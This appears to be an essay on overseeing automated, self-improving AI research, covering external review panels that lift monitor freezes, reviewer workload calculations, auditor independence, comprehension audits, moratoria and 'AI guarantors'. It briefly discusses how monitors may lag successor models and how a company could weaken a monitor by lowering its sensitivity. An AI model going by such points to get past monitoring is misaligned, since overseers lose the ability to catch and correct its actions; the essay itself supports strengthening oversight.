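Either monitor can freeze a run on its own, but only a person on the external panel can lift the freeze. Suppose the outside monitor freezes a run because a routine job is reading a folder that contains test questions. The engineers may be sure this is harmless, and they may be right, but they are under pressure to finish. Another AI model might repeat the mistake that let the job start. A panel member has neither problem, and can read the record and question the engineers before deciding whether to lift the freeze.

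A person must also approve the creation or promotion of each successor model. Before approval, the company can discard a flawed model with little loss. Afterwards, the new model may shape the one that follows, and monitors that could keep up with the old model may be less effective on the new one. The approval also limits how fast the cycle can run. If each approval takes ten working days, there can be only about 25 generations a year, however quickly the models work.

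*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) supports the same separation between proposing a lasting change and approving it. A signature from the panel would therefore be worth more than one from the team that built the successor, though the paper warns that using a different verifier doesn't guarantee independence.

Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each resembling something AI systems have done in experiments. They found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. Because the designers ran the test themselves, and only on paper, it is a useful check of the structure's logic but doesn't show how often it would work in practice.

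Safeguards in use also fail for mundane reasons. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that improved their own written rules, with a person approving the changes. Some of the automatic checks failed without alerting anyone, often because an input contained two items instead of one, or an unexpected space. The paper recommends that someone other than the author test each check. It also found that the amount of human work needed to run the process did not fall by itself.

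### A hundred cases a day

The panel's workload depends on three numbers:

hours of review a day = actions a day × share frozen × hours per case

If a company's research models take one million actions a day and the monitors freeze one in 10,000, the panel gets 100 cases a day. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes 50 hours. The table extends this calculation to other freeze rates, assuming each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day.

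| Share of actions frozen | Cases a day | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If one action in 10,000 went to the panel, it would need about 14 full-time members to cover every day, including weekends and holidays. A monitor that wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000 would seem very accurate, but it would send the panel ten times as many cases. Whoever sets the monitors' sensitivity therefore also decides how many people the panel needs. The company shouldn't control that setting on the outside monitor, because it could clear the queue by making the monitor less sensitive.

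Half an hour may also be too short. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that when METR investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR had AI models do much of the reading, which cost about $400,000, and still worried about whether those models were reliable.

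A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Most freezes would need far less background than that investigation did. But if even one case in 100 required reading such a transcript in full, the panel's daily workload would double.

Delays put pressure on the panel to approve quickly. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs in progress and the panel can decide 110 cases a day. The queue formula for expert committees gives an average wait of about 2.4 hours at 100 freezes a day, with ten runs frozen at any one time. At 109 freezes a day, the average wait is a full day and 109 runs are frozen, more than a tenth of the company's total.

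The company would complain, and it could probably show that most of the freezes were false alarms. If only one of the 100 daily cases is a real problem, a tired panel member who releases everything will be right 99 times out of 100. The harm from a delay is also immediately obvious, whereas the harm from a wrong release might not appear for months.

The panel could save time by grouping cases. If 30 freezes have the same harmless cause, it could approve one correction to the monitor instead of deciding each case separately. But that correction would need more care than any single release, because a mistake in it would affect every later run.

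### Why would a company agree to this?

Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes the company is willing, or legally required, to let another provider's model check its work. This is a demanding condition, because the other provider may be a direct competitor. The monitor could run on computers the competitor can't access and report only to the panel, but the company would still have to trust that arrangement with its most valuable secrets.

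Some American states are moving towards compulsory oversight. Illinois now requires audits of AI developers. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give independent verification organisations advance access to models and the power to question companies. These organisations could make recommendations but could not keep a run frozen.

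Directors may already have a legal reason to want better oversight. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards of companies using recursive self-improvement are exposed to lawsuits under Delaware's duty of oversight, which allows shareholders to sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor major risks. This threat might persuade a board to accept a panel. But shareholders usually sue only after the harm has occurred, and the duty doesn't require a board to give outsiders any power.

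### Finding people for the panel

Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong system of outside verification, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, similarly argues that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not yet exist.

It is even harder to find experts who are also independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that recently published conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. He argues that many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and that the same people hold roles in several of them. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser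 to Transluce.

According to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), the United Nations admitted to conflicts of interest on its AI panel after Byline Times reported the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Shared funders also make it more likely that the members of a panel will think alike, and so overlook the same things.

One reply is that not every member has to be an expert on frontier AI. A panel could pair an AI specialist with an experienced air accident investigator, for example, who would recognise an evasive answer without being able to write the code. At fourteen people per company, the six companies in the White House accord would need about 84, which a government could probably recruit if it paid well enough, though not by the end of January.

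### Approving work that nobody understands

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that it is still unclear what would make such approval meaningful. A panel could approve every successor model with little understanding of what it was approving.

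Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the problem starts inside the companies. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. If the staff who write the case for approval don't understand the work, the panel will be judging a summary that an AI system effectively wrote.

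One proposed remedy resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the session. No one has to know everything, but somebody on the team must understand each key aspect. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the process, and have good familiarity with the findings.

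If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

The auditors would examine only a sample of projects. If nobody understands 30 per cent of a company's projects, ten random audits have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Auditors should always examine the work behind a successor model, because it is too important to risk missing.

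A team could pass an audit and still not know why its model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues don't require teams to explain this, because nobody in the industry reliably can. The audits would show whether people understand what they did, but the panel would also need tests of the model itself. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so those tests would need constant revision.

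### If rivals refuse

A company that accepts a panel may fall behind one that doesn't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse the related choice of whether to start self-improvement when another party is deciding the same thing. Conitzer argues that there is no clear framework yet for thinking about the likely outcomes.

Whether a company will accept a panel voluntarily depends on how it values the possible outcomes. Suppose it scores the outcome at 8 if it and its rival both accept a panel, 4 if neither does, and 2 if it alone accepts. If racing ahead while only its rival has a panel scores 6, the company will accept a panel as long as it can confirm that its rival has one too. If racing ahead scores 9, it will refuse whatever its rival does, so panels would have to be compulsory.

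Companies often say they would slow down if others did, like the company that scores racing ahead at 6. The hard part for such a company is confirming that its rivals have slowed down. The copy of the gateway's record that Ginns and colleagues want kept outside the company could help, provided the rival does all its research through the gateway. A government could check for research elsewhere by tracking how companies use their chips, but an agreement between the United States and China would need much better tracking technology than exists now.

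### Limiting automated AI development

For people who doubt that any panel could keep up, an alternative is to restrict automated AI development itself. In September Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. The UN's human rights chief had urged the same. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on-site inspectors an excellent first step but not enough, because he doesn't trust private companies to police themselves.

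A limit has a big practical advantage over a panel because it reduces the work people have to check, but it is hard to define. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet researchers doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line. For instance, a ban on AI-written code would be easy to state, but it would stop much harmless work and might not stop an AI system from designing experiments.

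Ginns and colleagues object that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agrees to it and someone can verify compliance. They don't expect such an agreement. This is a strong objection to relying on a moratorium alone, but developers would also have to accept their proposed structure or be compelled to. A company that accepted a panel while its rivals continued without one would be in much the same position as a company that paused alone.

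Slowing down has more support inside the industry than this might suggest. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits and is also working on such tools. In August it became a partner in a project on controls for self-improving AI, with an $875,000 grant, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

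Others think the danger is overstated. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls recursive self-improvement speculative and treats the "intelligence explosion" as one of the promises of the AI boom. If he is right, there is less reason for a ban. But a million ordinary actions a day are enough to produce the panel's caseload, even without an explosion.

A limit could also depend on what the panel can handle:

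maximum actions a day = review hours available / (share frozen × hours per case)

If one action in 10,000 is frozen and each case takes half an hour to review, a panel with 20 hours a day could support 400,000 actions a day. A company that wanted to do more would have to pay for a larger panel, which seems much better than letting it rush a small one. The company would still be tempted to lower the freeze rate, which is another reason not to let it control the outside monitor's settings.

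### A named person for each project

Some researchers would start by making individuals responsible for AI-assisted work. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, suggests that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee this work and take responsibility for its integrity. The suggestion responds to a worry, explained in the Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research*, that nobody will clearly be responsible when an AI system's error causes harm. In *The Human Guarantee* (2026), early-career geoscientists similarly call for humans to be accountable for every scientific claim, whether or not AI helped produce it.

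A guarantor is much cheaper than a panel and needs no new law. A journal or funder could refuse work that has no guarantor. The role might also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

But people can easily sign a form without taking real responsibility for the research. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes AI agents that ran studies with human participants, warns that publishers will have to distinguish real accountability from superficial attestation. It adds that some human supervisors do a worse job than the checks built into an automated system.

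Guarantors would also struggle to keep up with the volume of papers. The FARS system wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, and a guarantor who spent half a day on each would need 83 working days to get through them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that more AI-generated research will require more human experts, and having guarantors would not change that. Limiting how many projects one person may guarantee would at least make the shortage of experts visible.

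A guarantor without the power to stop the work would be a "moral crumple zone", there mainly to take the blame. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who led the development of the early robot scientist Adam, proposes dividing responsibility more carefully, with a map for each project that shows who authorises the work, who monitors it, who can suspend it and who answers for it. In 2019, Jordan had borrowed a colleague's phrase to ask who "wears the orange jumpsuit" if AI research goes wrong.

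For most university research, a guarantor who can see the execution record and stop a run seems a reasonable start. Before publishing the work, a journal could ask the guarantor to explain it for half an hour without AI help, which would test the guarantor's understanding far better than a signature.
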